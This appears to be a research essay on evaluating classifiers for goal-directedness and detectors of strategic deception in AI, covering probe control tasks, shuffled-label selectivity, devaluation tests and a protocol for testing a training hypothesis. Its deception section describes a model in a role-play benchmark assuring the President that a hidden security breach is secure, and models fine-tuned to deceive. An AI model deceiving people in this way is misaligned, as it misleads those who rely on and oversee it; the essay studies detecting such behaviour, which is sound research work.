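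Complete lookup tables are impractical for large systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) notes that storing every possible answer from GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A researcher can instead train a network to copy a planner's moves from recorded runs. If the copy scores as well as the planner in familiar mazes but can't find the cheese when it is moved, a high goal-directedness rating for the copy suggests that the classifier responds to skill. The researcher has to test the copy first, because learning to imitate a planner well enough may involve learning to plan.

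Controls should also resemble the positive examples in everything except the property under study. A handwritten table looks nothing like a neural network, so a classifier could reject it without having learned anything about goals. A turn agent trained by reinforcement learning is a harder control because it has the usual traces of training. Scrambled policies are harder still, and Xu and Rivera's classifiers failed to give them lower ratings.

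*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a related check for probes. Researchers had trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations, and the probes were usually right. But a probe might recognise each word and memorise its usual label. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "table" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

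| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends them to states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising a state's position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which states count as successes.

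The same two controls would work for goals, with training methods in place of positions. Suppose behavioural tests find goals in 80 of 100 policies from method A and 20 of 100 from method B. A classifier that detects only the training method gets 80% on the real labels. It still gets 80% after the researcher shuffles the labels within each method, so its selectivity is zero. A classifier that gets 90% on the real labels must be using information about individual policies.

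A classifier cannot pass this check if its labels depend only on how each policy was trained. If every policy from method A is labeled "goal-directed" and every policy from method B is labeled "not goal-directed", shuffling the labels within a method changes nothing, so selectivity is zero however accurate the classifier is. The check requires labels that vary among policies trained the same way.

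Linguists have criticised selectivity on two grounds. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a random model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) asks why memorisation should count against a probe, since knowing a language partly depends on memory. Both objections are weaker when probing for goals. If the activations make the training method easy to recognise, the researcher needs to know, whether the fault lies in the activations or the probe. Memorising which methods produce which labels is also a mistake in a probe for goals, and the control should expose it.

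### Labels from behaviour, and checks against other measures

Devaluation tests can give different labels to policies trained by the same method. With training switched off, the researcher labels each policy by what it does after an outcome loses its value. The classifier gets only evidence from before the change. A sparsely trained policy that keeps pursuing the worthless outcome counts as evidence against the link between sparse training and goals.

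The classifier then learns to predict the test's results, including its mistakes. Suppose the test mislabels 10% of policies at random. A perfect goal detector would agree with it only 90% of the time, so a classifier that agreed 95% of the time must be predicting some of the mistakes. Agents with stored predictions of places pass a devaluation test but can't find a new route, so they would be labeled "goal-directed" unless the researcher also tested for rerouting. With several tests, the researcher can label only the policies that pass all of them or fail all of them, and keep those on which the tests disagree for later study.

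By this point the researcher has tested every policy, so the classifier would be useful for other systems that are too expensive or dangerous to test. Those systems are likely to be larger than the ones in the training set and trained differently, so the classifier's accuracy on held-out training methods matters much more than its accuracy on familiar ones.

The ratings should also agree with measures that work differently, such as MEG or edits to an agent's internal record of a target, and agree less closely with plain capability. Reading a network's weights doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier that is never given a test score can still learn to estimate one from the weights. *W2T* (2026) predicts both the attributes of a LoRA add-on's training data and its accuracy on a later task from the weights alone. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) summarises earlier work in which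 simple statistics of the weights predicted both training settings and performance.

To check for this, the researcher can correlate the classifier's ratings with benchmark scores and with devaluation results across many policies. If the first correlation is 0.9 and the second is 0.3, the classifier is mostly measuring capability. The correlation with capability need not be zero, because goals may help a policy succeed. Policies that differ in capability but get the same devaluation result should receive similar ratings, and comparing them is a more telling test.

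### The same problem in detecting deception

Smith and colleagues face a similar lack of labels. They want to evaluate programs that detect strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to accomplish some outcome. To label an example, a researcher has to say what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, and so must attribute a goal to the model before testing the detector.

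Deception differs from simpler behaviour that has the same effect. A stick insect misleads predators through its appearance. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. Finding out whether the dog is doing the same requires experiments, such as checking whether it changes its behaviour when its owner is obviously sceptical.

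Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one benchmark, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would probably write prompts like those in the benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Calling that answer a lie assumes that the model still believed it was Gemini.

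Goals are also hard to identify from tests, because a model that pursues an outcome may be playing a character, following an instruction or repeating a trained response. Smith and colleagues note that observers of animals can assume familiar drives, such as hunger and fear, and use them to infer beliefs. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

They assess five remedies:

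- Detecting statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intention. Such statements are easier to produce, but the researcher still has to establish what the model believes.
- Taking labels from a model's written reasoning. This works well when a model writes that it intends to deceive, but it labels all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector may learn to recognise only the written kind.
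- Fine-tuning models to deceive or to hold particular beliefs. The researcher still has to check whether the training produced a strategy or a reflex, and whether the model really holds the belief.
- Studying apparent deception in realistic tasks. A model's actions can then contradict what it says, but there are also more possible explanations for its behaviour.
- Hoping that detectors trained on simple cases will work on complex ones. They might, but researchers would need reliable complex examples to find out.

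Smith and colleagues regard these as useful but insufficient. The third has a further problem. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking. The differences between each model's activations and those of the original model on the first few tokens of unrelated text often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only talk to the models.

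A classifier trained on models fine-tuned to pursue goals might therefore learn to recognise narrow fine-tuning rather than goal pursuit. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces of narrow fine-tuning, but sometimes made the intended training less effective. A better safeguard is to fine-tune the goalless examples just as narrowly on the same subjects.

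Smith and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate a detector without labelling any examples. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that sometimes rewards lying, and only one has access to the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. They warn that the detector might just recognise situations in which lying is a good strategy, so researchers should try it on variations of the game.

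Researchers studying goal-directedness could use a similar contest. Suppose a guard has to keep agents away from the cheese with only a few gates. One gate is enough to stop a turn agent, but stopping an agent that plans takes a gate on every route. If a guard that sees the classifier's ratings does better than one that sees only the agents' test scores, the ratings contain useful information that the scores lack. The experimenter doesn't have to decide which agents have goals, but still has to rule out shortcuts.

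### A protocol for testing the training hypothesis

A researcher can test the training hypothesis without a classifier, and should do so before relying on one. Suppose the hypothesis is that reinforcement learning in mazes with varied layouts produces goal-directed policies. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real study would need to justify its own.

1. Before training, write down the tests, the thresholds and the possible targets besides the cheese, such as a corner of the maze. Freeze the program that scores the results. Rane did this and had predicted that weights would reveal the most about training data and outputs the least. The results contradicted the prediction, and the frozen protocol left little room to explain them away.
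2. Train 100 policies by reinforcement learning and 100 by imitating recorded runs, with the same mazes, similar amounts of training and similar final scores. Report how many policies from each group failed to reach the required score.
3. Switch off training. Put each policy in mazes where the usual route is blocked but a longer one is open, and in mazes where its apparent target is somewhere it never was during training. A policy passes if it reliably reaches the same kind of target in both, whether or not that target is the cheese.
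4. Run the same tests on planners and on policies made of stored responses. If fewer than 95% of the planners pass, or more than 10% of the stored-response policies do, the tests are faulty and support no conclusion.
5. Give copies of the policies that failed some training in the changed mazes. If the copies can't learn them, the mazes may be too hard, and the original failures are weak evidence that goals were absent.
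6. Repeat the experiment in several kinds of environment, and treat each environment, rather than each policy, as the main unit of evidence.

If at least 70 of the 100 policies trained by reinforcement learning pass in most environments, the results support the hypothesis. If the imitators pass just as often, the varied mazes probably explain the result better than reinforcement learning does. Only after these comparisons would it make sense to train a classifier on the test results, hold out whole training methods, and compare its accuracy with the shuffled-label control. A classifier that can't beat that control is no use for judging other systems.

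The hypothesis fails for these environments if no more than 30 of the 100 policies pass, the planners pass, and the retrained copies show that the mazes were within the policies' ability. If between 30 and 70 policies pass, the question stays open. The researcher has to accept that the hypothesis failed even if all 100 policies scored perfectly in the original mazes.
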